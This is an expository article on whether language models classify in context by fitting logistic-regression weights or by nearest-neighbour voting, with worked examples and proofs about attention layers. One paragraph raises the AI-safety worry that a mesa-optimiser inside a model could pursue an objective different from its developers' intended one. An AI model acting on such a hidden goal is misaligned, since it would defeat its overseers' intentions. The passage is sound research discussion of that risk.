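# Nearest-neighbour shortcuts and the search for logistic regression weights in in-context classification

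## The question and the basic terms

In-context classification is the labelling of a new input by a language model that has a few labelled examples in its prompt. Nobody retrains the model for the task, and its own parameters (the numbers that training fixed) stay as they were. A prompt of this kind can be very plain:

```
Input = 2, 1, output = +1
Input = 1, 3, output = +1
Input = -1, -2, output = -1
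Input = -3, -1, output = -1
Input = 1, 2, output =
```

The last line holds the query, the input that still lacks a label. A model that continues the text with "+1" has classified the query. It may have derived a general rule from the four examples and applied that rule to the query. Or it may have found the example closest to the query (1, 2), which is (1, 3), and copied that example's label. Both methods give the same answer, but a researcher would find different computations inside the model.

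Language models can do tasks like this with real data. *Who models the models that model models*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The test used a textbook dataset of 150 iris flowers from three species, with the measurements rescaled to integers and written as lines such as "Input = 83, 40, 58, 20, output = 1". With 75 labelled flowers in the prompt, the largest version of GPT-3 labelled 95.73% of the other flowers correctly, averaged over five shuffles of the data. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) used a harder test, with inputs of 16 random integers and 16 examples per class. The largest Codex model, a code-writing model related to GPT-3, beat random guessing by 19%, and no smaller one did so by more than 9%.

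Researchers write the prompt as a sequence x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ, x_q, where each x is a list of numbers, each y is its label and x_q is the query. In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) compare the scores that the model assigns to the possible next words and take the label with the highest score as its answer. In theoretical work, the examples usually come from a known rule. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, Zhang and Cao (2026) draw a hidden list of numbers and some random inputs, then use the hidden list to determine every label as the next paragraphs describe.

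### Two ways to label the query

Logistic regression is a standard method for learning a rule with two possible labels, +1 and −1. The rule consists of a weight vector w, which has one number for each number in the input. To classify an input x, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The result, w·x, gives the label by its sign, and a formula turns it into a probability:

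p(y = +1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x))

If w = (1, 1) and the query x is (1, 2), then w·x is 3, the label is +1 and its probability is about 0.95. Doubling every number in w does not change the sign of w·x, so, as Zhang and Cao point out, the labels depend only on the direction of w and not on its length. A rule that needs a constant term can have one if every input gets an extra entry that always equals 1.

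Fitting means choosing w so that the examples' actual labels come out as probable. The probability of the correct label y is 1 / (1 + exp(−y w·x)), and the negative logarithm of that number is the loss for one example. Logistic regression minimises the sum over all examples:

L(w) = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ))

For the four examples above, w = (0, 0) gives every label a probability of one half, and the total loss is about 2.77. At w = (1, 1) the loss is about 0.13. A computer usually gets from the first w to the second by gradient descent, repeatedly computing the direction in which the loss falls fastest and moving w a small step that way. Some papers use the term "logistic regression" more loosely. Zhang and Cao, for example, use the loss exp(−y w·x) instead of the logarithmic one, as they explain in a footnote. The two losses behave alike once the examples are well on the correct side of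 the boundary.

The nearest-neighbour rule needs no fitting. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) compares trained transformers with a common version called kNN, which computes the squared distance from the query to every example, picks the k closest, and gives the query the label that most of them carry. With k = 1, the rule is called 1-NN and copies the label of the closest example. In the prompt above, the squared distances from (1, 2) to the four examples are 2, 1, 20 and 25. The second example is closest, so 1-NN gives the query +1. With k = 3, the closest examples are two positives and one negative, so the majority label is still +1.

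Logistic regression is a parametric method: it condenses the examples into a fixed set of numbers before predicting. For inputs like these, even ten thousand examples reduce to two numbers, and the examples could be deleted after the fit. The nearest-neighbour rule is non-parametric because it needs the examples themselves for every query. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to transformers. A parametric solution first infers the weights from the prompt and then uses them on the query, while a non-parametric one weighs the examples by their similarity to the query. The paper calls the second kind a shortcut because it may work only for inputs like those the model met in training. The term is somewhat unfair, since comparing a query with known cases is a respectable statistical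 method with a long history.

Some parametric methods do not minimise a loss. The prototype rule, for example, stores only the average example of each class and gives the query the label of the closer average. Evidence against nearest neighbours is therefore not always evidence of logistic regression, though it is easily mistaken for it.

### Where the weights would have to be

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits its prompt into tokens (short pieces of text) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors, called activations, pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates all of them. The model computes its activations anew for each prompt, while its parameters stay fixed. So if a model fits a logistic regression to the examples in its prompt, the weight vector w must be in the activations, because it changes with the examples.

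Attention moves information from one token's position to another. At the query's position, for example, a layer scores each earlier position by how well its vector matches the query's. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one. The layer then mixes information from the earlier positions in those proportions and adds the mixture to the query's vector. If the examples most similar to the query get the largest shares, and the information is their labels, then attention acts as a weighted vote of the examples. A second step in each layer, the feed-forward step, transforms each vector separately.

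A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a quantity, the probe target, from a larger model's activations. They freeze the larger model, run it on many prompts, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe on them. Then they test the probe on prompts not used in its training. If the probe still does well, that layer contains information from which the target can be computed.

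Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, did this for linear regression, where the label is the number w·x rather than its sign. They hypothesised that transformers learn in context "by encoding smaller models in their activations". Their probes could recover the weights that an ordinary least-squares fit would produce from the late layers of a transformer trained on such problems. MIT's own account, *Solving a machine-learning mystery*, quotes a researcher's conclusion that "the linear model is in there somewhere".

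### The step from good answers to hidden weights

We cannot carry this conclusion over to classification without examining the model's activations. Even if the model and a logistic regression would both classify well given the same examples, it doesn't follow that the model's activations contain the regression's weights.

Some researchers describe in-context classification as fitting a model to the examples. On the iris data, logistic regression scored 96.26%, almost the same as GPT-3, and *Who models the models that model models* interprets the experiments as favouring the view that "there is some quite explicit model-fitting going on". The paper also calls the work exploratory and discourages readers from drawing conclusions about the mechanism from the accuracy figures. Zhang and Cao likewise say that transformers typically fit a predictor to the examples implicitly and then apply it to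 the query.

One gap in the argument is that it refers to "the weights" as if only one set would work. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) both label all four examples in the opening prompt correctly, as do countless others. A researcher looking for the weights has to decide which ones to look for, and correct answers alone don't determine that.

The other, more basic gap is that the model may never compute a weight vector. A nearest-neighbour rule with k = 5 scored 95.73% on the iris flowers, the same as the largest GPT-3 model, and a commenter on the post suggested that the mechanism might be something "not unlike kNN". Some of the post's other results are direct evidence against plain logistic regression. In one of its nine artificial tasks, no straight line can separate the classes. Logistic regression got 47.78% there, no better than chance, while the largest GPT-3 model got 70% and the nearest-neighbour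 rule 90%. These percentages are rough because there were only 90 test points, but GPT-3 was not fitting one weight vector to the raw coordinates on that task.

The methods also tie on ordinary text. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared kNN and logistic regression as rival accounts of in-context learning, giving both methods the same examples as three language models. On a set of news articles, with ten examples per query, both classical methods reached an accuracy of 0.88, and the language models reached 0.88 or 0.89. They note that methods with equal accuracy can still behave differently, because they can make the same number of mistakes on different inputs.

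In the opening prompt, each negative example is the mirror image of a positive one across the line where the two coordinates sum to zero. Because of this symmetry, gradient descent from w = (0, 0) arrives at the direction (1, 1), and the 1-NN boundary is exactly that line. The two methods therefore agree on every possible query, so no number of correct answers could distinguish them.

In ordinary in-context classification, the model only has to output a label, so it doesn't have to produce weights. Zhang and Cao study a variant, "in-context weight prediction", in which the transformer has to output the weight vector itself.

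None of this shows that the nearest-neighbour account is true. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) compared the scores of a small trained transformer with those of a similarity-weighted average of the labels and found only a weak correlation. Also, a given language model may not do everything a transformer can learn to do. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) observe in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning* that most of the evidence for inner learning algorithms comes from small transformers trained on artificial tasks. They compared the answers of eight pretrained language models with those of several simple learners, and the prototype rule fitted best, ahead of 1-NN and a linear classifier trained by gradient descent.

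### Why the method matters

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines mechanistic interpretability as a field that aims to understand the computations that give neural networks their capabilities. A transformer that actually fitted a logistic regression while reading its prompt would be a striking case, because training would have produced a learning algorithm inside the network that nobody wrote. *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how this might happen. The transformer would first sort its prompt into inputs and targets, as if assembling a small dataset, and later layers would then optimise a temporary set of weights on that dataset.

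Researchers in AI safety call a trained system that runs an optimisation of its own a mesa-optimiser. They worry that this inner optimisation could pursue a different objective from the one the system's developers trained for. *A Review of In-Context Learning Hypotheses for Automated AI Alignment Research* therefore argues that it matters which algorithm a model approximates, since some would be more alarming than others. A logistic regression on flower measurements is practically harmless, so the question here is whether inner learners arise at all. Opinions differ on how good the evidence is. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* agrees that the claim "would be big if true" but expresses disappointment with two papers that make it.

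Knowing which method a model uses is also useful in practice, because two methods that agree on familiar inputs can disagree on unusual ones. Suppose we delete the fourth example from the opening prompt and ask about the point (−9, 5), which is far from the three remaining examples. Its nearest neighbour is (1, 3), so 1-NN gives +1, while a logistic regression fitted to those three examples gives −1. Someone who knew the model's method could predict its answer there without running it.

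A model with explicit weights is not necessarily more reliable. Mittal and colleagues tested this by building transformers in which the query cannot attend to the examples. One part of the network compresses the examples into a short vector, and another part labels the query from that vector alone, which rules out nearest neighbours. They then tested the models on queries from a distribution three times as wide as in training. On classification these models did about as well as standard transformers, and on regression both kinds got much worse. The short vector often contained the right weights, but the second part of the network had not learned to apply them properly to the query. When they replaced that part with the true formula, performance on the unfamiliar queries improved considerably.

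## Why many weight vectors fit the same few examples

Mittal and colleagues generated the tasks they studied, so they knew the right weights when they checked whether a short vector contained them. The examples in a prompt are seldom enough to identify the right weights, and two weight vectors that both fit the examples can give the same query different labels.

### Five points in the plane

A slightly more regular version of the opening prompt has two positive examples, A = (2, 1) and B = (1, 2), and two negative examples, C = (−1, −2) and D = (−2, −1). The classifier has no constant term.

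A weight vector w = (w₁, w₂) labels A correctly if 2w₁ + w₂ > 0, and B if w₁ + 2w₂ > 0. C and D are the mirror images of B and A through the origin, with opposite labels, so they add no new conditions. Each condition allows half of all directions. Measured anticlockwise from the first axis, these run from −63.4° to 116.6° for A and from −26.6° to 153.4° for B. They overlap in a 143° arc from −26.6° to 116.6°, and every w that points into this arc labels all four examples correctly. The set of all such vectors, called the version space, is a wedge that starts at the origin and extends outward without limit.

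Now add a fifth example, E = (4, −1), with a positive label. It requires 4w₁ − w₂ > 0, which excludes every direction above 76.0° and leaves an arc of 102.5°. That is still a wide choice. For the query q = (3, −3.5), the vector (1, 0) gives w·q = 3 and the label +, while (1, 1) gives w·q = −0.5 and the label −. Both vectors fit all five examples. The label changes at 40.6°, with + below that angle and − above it, and about two thirds of the arc lies on the + side. (1-NN also gives +, because E is the closest example.)

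Queries like q are common. With A to D alone, different members of the version space give different labels to 80% of all query directions, and adding E lowers the figure only to 57%. Cover (1964) calls such queries "ambiguous" in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*.

### Why the length has no best value

The examples do not fix the length of w either, since changing the length never changes a predicted label. Of two vectors that fit and point the same way, the longer one always has the lower logistic loss. For w = c(1, 1), the product y w·x equals 3c at each of A to D, so the total loss is 4 log(1 + exp(−3c)). That is 0.194 for c = 1, 0.0099 for c = 2 and 0.0005 for c = 3. The loss approaches zero as c grows but never reaches it, so no w minimises it. A fitting program will still return weights for these four points, but they depend on when it stops.

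The loss has no minimum whenever the examples are separable, meaning that at least one linear classifier labels them all correctly. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, credit the exact condition to a 1984 theorem by Albert and Anderson. The loss has a minimum if and only if the examples overlap, meaning that every nonzero w puts at least one example strictly on the wrong side. It also has no minimum in the borderline case, where no w separates the examples but some nonzero w puts certain examples exactly on the boundary and none on the wrong side.

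Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, explain why the logistic loss has no minimum when some direction separates the examples. Unless the inputs all lie in a smaller subspace, the loss is strictly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere and can have at most one minimum. A strictly convex function that has a minimum must rise without limit in every direction away from it. The logistic loss never rises along a separating direction, so it cannot have a minimum. Statisticians say in this case that the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) describes at least one component of the estimate as infinite.

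The length of the weight vector does affect the model's confidence. At q, the vector (1, 1) gives − with probability 0.62, and (3, 3) gives − with probability 0.82.

Weights are much easier to identify in linear regression. If the labels were the exact numbers w·x, A and B would give two equations in two unknowns, which would determine w. Even with too few examples to determine w, the weight vectors that fit would form a flat set with a shortest member. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws this contrast and concludes that for separable classification the meaningful object is a limiting direction. So although Akyürek and colleagues recovered least-squares weights from a transformer, we can't infer from their result which weights to look for when the labels are only signs.

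### How often a few examples are separable

Separable examples are the normal case when the inputs have many dimensions. Cover published the standard count in 1965. Suppose N points lie in d dimensions, in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2^N ways to label them + or −, and the number of these that a linear classifier without a constant term can reproduce is

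C(N, d) = 2 · Σₖ₌₀^(d−1) binom(N − 1, k)

where binom(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of N − 1.

Orhan (2014) derives the formula in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* by adding one point at a time. If some boundary that produces a separable labelling of the existing points also passes through the new point, a tiny shift of that boundary can put the new point on either side, so the old labelling extends to two new ones. Otherwise the new point's label is forced, and the old labelling extends to only one. The number of labellings of the first kind is C(N, d − 1), because requiring the boundary to pass through a given point uses up one dimension. Hence C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1), starting from a single point, which has two labellings.

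When N is at most d, the formula counts every labelling as separable, even nonsense ones. When N = 2d, exactly half of the labellings are separable. In the plane, the formula reduces to 2N, which gives 8 of the 16 labellings for four points and 10 of the 32 for five. Only 4 of the 16 labellings of points A to D are separable, because A and D lie on one line through the origin and B and C lie on another, which breaks the general-position condition. Adding E makes it 6 of 32.

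The 2023 test of Codex mentioned earlier had 32 examples with 16 numbers each, so N = 2d, and half of all possible labellings have a perfect linear classifier. Cover also worked out how often a new point is ambiguous. If the classifier has no constant term, the argument about shifting the boundary gives the share of separable labellings that leave the point ambiguous as C(N, d − 1)/C(N, d). For 32 examples in 16 dimensions, this is 72%. The figure treats all separable labellings as equally likely. Real classes often form clusters, and training methods tend to put the boundary in the middle of the gap. Cover says his analysis leaves out both effects.

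Cover's count concerns labels that have nothing to do with the inputs. Candès and Sur asked what happens when they do. In their model the inputs are Gaussian (random numbers that follow a bell curve) and a true weight vector sets the probability of each label through the logistic formula. The signal strength γ measures how widely w·x varies from one input to the next. A large γ means that most labels agree with the sign of w·x. As N and d grow with d/N held near a constant, the fitted weights exist almost surely if d/N is below a threshold h(γ), and almost surely do not exist above it. For balanced classes the threshold is

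h(γ) = min over t of E[max(tV − Z, 0)²]

where E is an average over random draws, Z is a standard Gaussian number, and V is an example's label times its input's coordinate along the true direction. With no signal the formula gives h = 1/2, which is Cover's result again. As γ grows, h falls towards 0.

They tested this on simulated sets of 4,000 examples, with 50 sets per setting. When 90% of the labels were positive regardless of the input, the fit existed in every set if d/N was below 0.24 and in none if it was above 0.28. The predicted threshold was 0.255. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) proves similar thresholds for a wider family of input distributions and for other models with two possible outcomes.

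Chardon and colleagues explain that a stronger signal makes the fit less likely to exist because labels that nearly always agree with the true w are likely to be separable by w itself or by a vector close to it. A strong signal therefore makes the direction of w easier to estimate and its length harder. If the labels contain no errors, the true w separates every data set, so the fitted weights never exist, however long the prompt. Zhang and Cao use error-free labels and require only that a predicted weight vector match the true direction.

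### The candidates for "the" weights

A search for the weights inside a model could look for any of several vectors. One is the true w, which generated the labels. Given the five points, it could lie anywhere in the arc from −26.6° to 76.0°, so a model that sees only the examples cannot compute it exactly.

The maximum-margin solution is the direction in the version space that keeps the closest example as far as possible from the boundary. For A to D this is (1, 1), with all four examples at distance 3/√2, or about 2.12. Any tilt away from (1, 1) brings A or B closer to the boundary. Adding E removes more than a quarter of the version space but doesn't change the maximum-margin direction. An extra example can't increase the greatest achievable distance, and (1, 1) still achieves the old one because (1, 1)·(4, −1) is also 3.

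A penalised fit minimises L(w) + (λ/2)|w|², where |w| is the length of w and λ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows with the length of w, so a minimum exists even for separable examples. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) note in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that this minimum is unique for each λ. But the examples don't determine which λ to use, and different values give weight vectors that differ in both direction and length.

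The Bayesian posterior mean starts from a prior, a probability distribution over w before any examples arrive. It averages all weight vectors, weighting each by its prior probability times the probability of the observed labels given that vector. If the prior is uniform over directions and the labels contain no errors, this is a plain average over the version space, which in the plane points along the middle of the arc. For A to D that is 45°, the same as the maximum-margin direction. Adding E moves it to 24.7°, which is 20° from the maximum-margin direction for all five examples.

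The last candidate, gradient descent stopped after t steps, also depends on a free choice, t. The table gives the directions of these candidates on the five points. Here gradient descent starts at (0, 0) and uses a step size of 0.1 on the total loss.

| Candidate | Direction | Label for q |
|---|---|---|
| True w | anywhere from −26.6° to 76.0° | + or − |
| Posterior mean, all directions equally likely | 24.7° | + |
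| Gradient descent, 1 step | 26.6° | + |
| Penalised fit, λ = 1 | 35° | + |
| Gradient descent, 1,000 steps | 39° | + |
| Penalised fit, λ = 0.0001 | 41.3° | − |
| Gradient descent, 1,000,000 steps | 41.6° | − |
| Maximum-margin solution | 45° | − |

The weight vector in every row fits all five examples. A probe trained for one of these vectors may get a mediocre score simply because the model computes another.

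Another way to choose weights is to treat the labels +1 and −1 as plain numbers and fit them by least squares, as in linear regression. On the five points this gives (1/3, 1/3), the same direction as the maximum-margin solution, because all five examples are the same distance from that solution's boundary. When the distances are unequal, the two directions usually differ. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) reports that the shortest least-squares vector also separates the examples, with high probability, when the inputs have far more dimensions than there are examples.

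*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) observes that some directions that fit the training data generalise well and others do not, so the choice among them also affects accuracy. Standard theory supports choosing a large margin, because it guarantees a low error rate on new inputs for a classifier that keeps its examples far from the boundary.

### Where gradient descent ends up, and how slowly

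Gradient descent has no margin in its objective, yet it approaches the maximum-margin direction anyway. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for the logistic loss and any separable data set, provided that the step size is small enough. The starting point doesn't matter. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest vector with y w·x ≥ 1 for every example, and it points in the maximum-margin direction. The first term grows without limit, while the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets, so the first term eventually determines the direction of the weight vector.

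This happens because the loss makes an example's contribution to each step shrink exponentially as y w·x grows. Once w is long, the examples closest to the boundary contribute far more than all the others, so each further step is in effect a weighted sum of those few. The maximum-margin vector is also a weighted sum of the examples closest to its boundary, and the proof shows that the direction of w converges to that of this vector. Soudry and colleagues illustrated the result with four points arranged much like A to D and twelve others farther from the boundary. The maximum-margin direction was again (1, 1).

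But while the loss falls roughly as 1/t, the distance between the normalised w(t) and its limit falls only as 1/log t. On the five points, we can see this by splitting w into a part along (1, 1) and a part along (1, −1). The first part grows like (log t)/3 in each coordinate. The second settles near 0.29, because E keeps tilting the vector towards the first axis. This tilt persists but becomes small relative to the growing first part. The direction of w is still about 6° from the maximum-margin direction after a thousand steps and more than 3° from it after a million. Coming within 1° would take around 10²¹ steps.

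During gradient descent, the weights classify the query q as + from the first step until about step 28,000, and as − after that. They classify all five examples correctly from the first step. The total loss on those examples is already below 0.0001 when the label of q changes, so somebody watching only the training loss would have stopped long before then.

Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that with a fixed step size, the logistic loss achieves the best possible rate of convergence in a large family of losses. Losses that fall off more slowly than those in this family don't lead to the maximum-margin direction. Convergence is much faster when the steps do not shrink along with the gradient. Soudry and colleagues cite a rate of log t/√t for such a normalised scheme.

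The result also depends on the optimiser. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam reached zero training error but not the maximum-margin direction, whereas adding momentum to gradient descent did not change the limit. They also warn that when the constant term is handled by adding an entry of 1 to each input, gradient descent maximises the margin in the enlarged space, which does not give the usual maximum-margin boundary in the original space. "The weights that gradient descent would find" is therefore an incomplete description of a candidate unless it also specifies the variant of gradient descent and the treatment of the constant term.

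The direction of the penalised fit also tends to the maximum-margin direction as λ shrinks to zero, which Soudry and colleagues say Rosset and others (2004) proved. Before that limit, the directions of the penalised fit and gradient descent can differ. Wu and colleagues compare gradient descent after t steps of size η with the penalised fit at λ = 1/(ηt), and prove that the angle between them is never more than 45°. This bound holds for smooth convex losses in general, and on separable data the angle tends to zero.

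### What noise, a prior and more examples change

A single wrong label can fix both the direction and the length of the weight vector. If we replace E with a new point F = (1, 1), labelled −, no w fits all five examples, because A and B together require w₁ + w₂ to be positive and F requires it to be negative. The version space is then empty, and the logistic loss has exactly one minimum, at about w = (0.63, 0.63).

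In high dimensions, a weight vector can still fit every example when some labels are wrong. This is always possible if the examples are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as examples. The true w then usually lies outside the version space because it disagrees with the wrong labels, and every vector inside the version space fits those errors. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues with 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, gradient descent did well at first, but its error on new data grew once it began to fit every example. They also prove that, for a broad class of such problems, any vector that fits all the examples needs exponentially many of them to reach a small excess error, while gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time needs only polynomially many. Their stopping time depends on the true w, so the result shows what early stopping can achieve but not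 how to choose the stopping time in practice. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a model with noisy labels in its prompt should hold the maximum-margin weights.

A prior can narrow the choice of w when the examples alone do not determine it. Suppose only two rules are possible, w = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), so that the label depends on one coordinate. A to D fit both rules, but E fits only the first, so q must be positive. A model trained on many tasks of this kind could learn such a prior and predict labels confidently where a fit from scratch would be arbitrary. A softer prior works similarly. If the entries of w are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance σ², the most probable w given the examples is the penalised fit with λ = 1/σ². The posterior mean generally differs from this fit, so even with a known prior there are two candidates for w.

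More examples shrink the version space. If the labels are error-free and the inputs cover all directions, every weight vector left in it approaches the true direction. Zhang and Cao show that the error of the weights their transformer outputs is at most of order d/n for n examples, up to logarithmic factors, which matches a known lower limit for learning such rules. However many error-free examples there are, they don't determine the length of w. With noisy labels and a fixed number of dimensions, the length can be learned too, because under the logistic model the rate of wrong labels depends on it. Chardon and colleagues recall the classical result that, in this case, the fitted weights exist with probability tending to one and approach the true w at a rate of 1/√n.

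## Classifying by comparing the query with the examples

A model that compares the query with the examples computes none of these weight vectors, so it does not have to choose among them. A single attention step in a transformer can do most of this comparison.

### One attention step as a vote

Suppose that each example has one position in the model, and that the vector at this position contains both the input xᵢ and the label yᵢ. If s(xᵢ, q) is the score of an example, which is high when the example resembles the query q, the attention step averages the labels by their softmax shares:

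ŷ = Σᵢ yᵢ exp(β s(xᵢ, q)) / Σⱼ exp(β s(xⱼ, q))

A softmax vote with labels +1 and −1 gives a weighted average between −1 and 1, and the sign of that average is the predicted label. Statisticians call this kind of averaging kernel regression. The kernel is the function that measures similarity, here exp(β s).

The number β controls how sharply the vote favours the best matches. At β = 0, every example has the same share and ŷ is the average label. The ratio of example i's share to example j's is exp(β(sᵢ − sⱼ)), so as β grows, even a small advantage in score makes this ratio large. In the limit, the best match has the whole vote and the step copies its label. If the score is minus the squared distance, the best match is the closest example and the limit is 1-NN.

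Attention computes dot products and not distances, but the two are closely related:

−|xᵢ − q|² = 2xᵢ·q − |xᵢ|² − |q|²

The last term is the same for every example, so it cancels when the softmax divides by the total. If all the examples have the same length, the middle term cancels too. Otherwise the model must get |xᵢ|² from somewhere else, such as an earlier layer that stores it at the example's position.

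The vote is a non-parametric method because a new query changes all the shares, and the model never needs a summary of the examples that is independent of the query. The exponential is essential because, if the weights were plain dot products, the sum Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·q) would equal (Σ yᵢxᵢ)·q, and the single weight vector Σ yᵢxᵢ could replace the examples.

### The vote on the five points

The table shows how the points A to E vote on the query q = (3, −3.5) when the score is the negative squared distance and β = 0.1.

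| Example | Label | Squared distance to q | Share | Share without E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 1) | + | 21.25 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| B = (1, 2) | + | 34.25 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| C = (−1, −2) | − | 18.25 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| D = (−2, −1) | − | 31.25 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| E = (4, −1) | + | 7.25 | 0.58 | |

The positive examples together have a share of 0.76, so the vote gives q the label +. At β = 1, E alone has more than 99.99% of the vote. The label is + for every positive β, because E is closer to q than C is, and A is closer than D.

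Without E, the negative examples win the vote by 0.57 to 0.43. They win for every positive β because C is closer to q than A is, and D is closer than B is. Adding E therefore changes the label of q from − to +, both in the vote and in 1-NN, while the maximum-margin weights stay at (1, 1) and still give −. E changes the 1-NN answer for every query that is closest to E and was previously labelled −. These queries form a wedge with its tip at (1.5, −1.5), where x₁ + x₂ < 0 and 5x₁ + x₂ > 6.

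On A to D alone, no query could reveal the difference, because these points have the same mirror symmetry as the opening prompt. For any query x,

|x − C|² − |x − A|² = |x − D|² − |x − B|² = 6(x₁ + x₂)

1-NN and the maximum-margin classifier therefore both label the query by the sign of x₁ + x₂, except for ties on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. The softmax vote agrees with both at any positive β, because each positive example outweighs its mirror image on one side of the line and is outweighed by it on the other.

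### Joining each label to its input

The calculation assumed that a single vector contains both an input and its label. In a written prompt, they are separate tokens, and the label comes after the input. If the attention step matched the query against the input tokens, it would copy the inputs instead of the labels. The model therefore first has to move information about each input to the position of its label.

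Transformers have a well-known mechanism that does something similar. Each attention layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and score the earlier positions in different ways. Suppose a text contains the token "Harry" followed by "Potter", and "Harry" then appears again. A head in one layer copies information about each token into the vector of the next token, so the vector for "Potter" records that "Harry" came before it. At the second "Harry", a head in a later layer attends mostly to positions that record "Harry" as the previous token and copies the token there, which makes "Potter" the likely continuation. Researchers call the second head an induction head.

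In classification, the input replaces "Harry" and the label replaces "Potter". A new input rarely repeats an old one exactly, so the match has to be approximate. A head that gives larger shares of its attention to better matches computes a softmax vote.

A head can attend to the labels without comparing the query with the examples. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a common way to find induction heads in classification prompts. The procedure puts eight examples before each of 50 queries, adds up each head's attention from the final colon to the label tokens, and keeps the top 3% of heads. A head could pass this test by attending equally to every label, although it would then only compute the average label.

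### Training a layer to act as 1-NN

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) proved in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* that gradient descent can produce a vote of this kind in a single attention layer with one head. In their setup, each position contains both an input and its label, so the layer does not have to join them. They also fixed the part of the layer that determines what it copies, so the output is always a weighted average of labels and training changes only the scores.

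The training inputs are random points on a sphere of radius 1. The labels are uncorrelated with one another and can be coin flips independent of the inputs. The correct answer for each query is defined as the label of the closest example. With 500 random examples on an ordinary sphere, the + and − regions form an irregular patchwork that no linear rule could reproduce.

Placing the inputs on a sphere simplifies the problem. All inputs have the same length, so the example closest to the query always has the largest dot product with it. The inputs also have no preferred direction, so neither does the gradient, and this reduces the scoring matrix to two numbers, ξ₁ and ξ₂. The first multiplies the dot product xᵢ·q and equals 2β in the formula above. The second lowers the score of the query's own position, which has no label.

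Even with two numbers the loss is not convex, so gradient descent could get stuck. Li and colleagues show that it does not if ξ₂ starts large enough and the prompt has at least on the order of √d log d examples. Both numbers then grow without limit, with ξ₂ pulling ahead of ξ₁, and the training loss tends to zero. The growth is roughly logarithmic in the number of steps. The layer approaches 1-NN without ever reaching it, much as the length of the weight vector keeps growing in logistic regression on separable data.

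The trained layer also imitates 1-NN on prompts unlike those in training, including prompts whose labels depend on the inputs, as long as the inputs stay on the sphere. One part of the bound on its error shrinks with further training, and the other depends on how often a query lies near a 1-NN boundary, where an example with a different label is almost as close as the closest one. If the squared distances to these two examples always differ by more than some fixed amount, the layer's rounded answers match 1-NN exactly after enough training steps.

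Li and colleagues then trained such layers from random parameters instead of the special starting point, with 16 to 64 examples in 8 or 16 dimensions. The layers still learned the rule, though more slowly with more examples or dimensions.

This is good evidence that attention can learn 1-NN when the training answers come from 1-NN, but much weaker evidence about a model trained on labels from a hidden weight vector, or on ordinary text. The layer in the theorem can only average the examples' labels, so it could not have fitted weights to the examples even if that had been the better method.

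### Counting more than one neighbour

Taking a majority vote among the k closest examples is harder for a single layer than copying the label of the closest one. Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought*, prove that one attention layer cannot compute this vote in a single pass for any odd k above 1 if the prompt has at least k + 2 examples. Whatever its parameters, the layer gets some prompt wrong, even among prompts whose distances are all clearly different.

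The reason is easiest to see for k = 3. Apart from a common divisor, how much an example's label influences the total depends on the example's position in the prompt and its distance from the query, not on how many other examples are closer. Suppose the three closest examples are G, H and J, with G the closest. If H and J share one label and G has the other, the majority label is that of H and J, so their combined influence has to exceed G's. Now suppose two other examples move closer to the query than G, while G, H and J stay where they are. G is now the third-closest example, and H and J no longer count. If the two new neighbours have opposite labels, G's label decides the majority whatever the labels of H and J are, so G's influence has to exceed that of H and J combined, which contradicts the first requirement.

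The layer can succeed if it takes several steps. Chain of thought usually means that a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Here the intermediate steps are vectors, each containing the query, a running total of labels and a record of the examples already counted. At each step the layer penalises the examples in the record so that it retrieves the closest one not yet counted, then adds that example's label to the total. On the five points with k = 3, the layer would retrieve E, then C, then A. The running total would go from 1 to 0 and back to 1, so q would get the label +.

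The penalty is 2 because dot products between points on a sphere of radius 1 lie between −1 and 1, so subtracting 2 from a counted example's dot product puts it below all the uncounted ones. Wu and Cao prove that gradient descent finds this ratio between penalty and dot product when it starts with all scores at zero. The training target covers only the first step, in which the layer retrieves the closest example and records its position. Repeating this learned step gives kNN for larger k.

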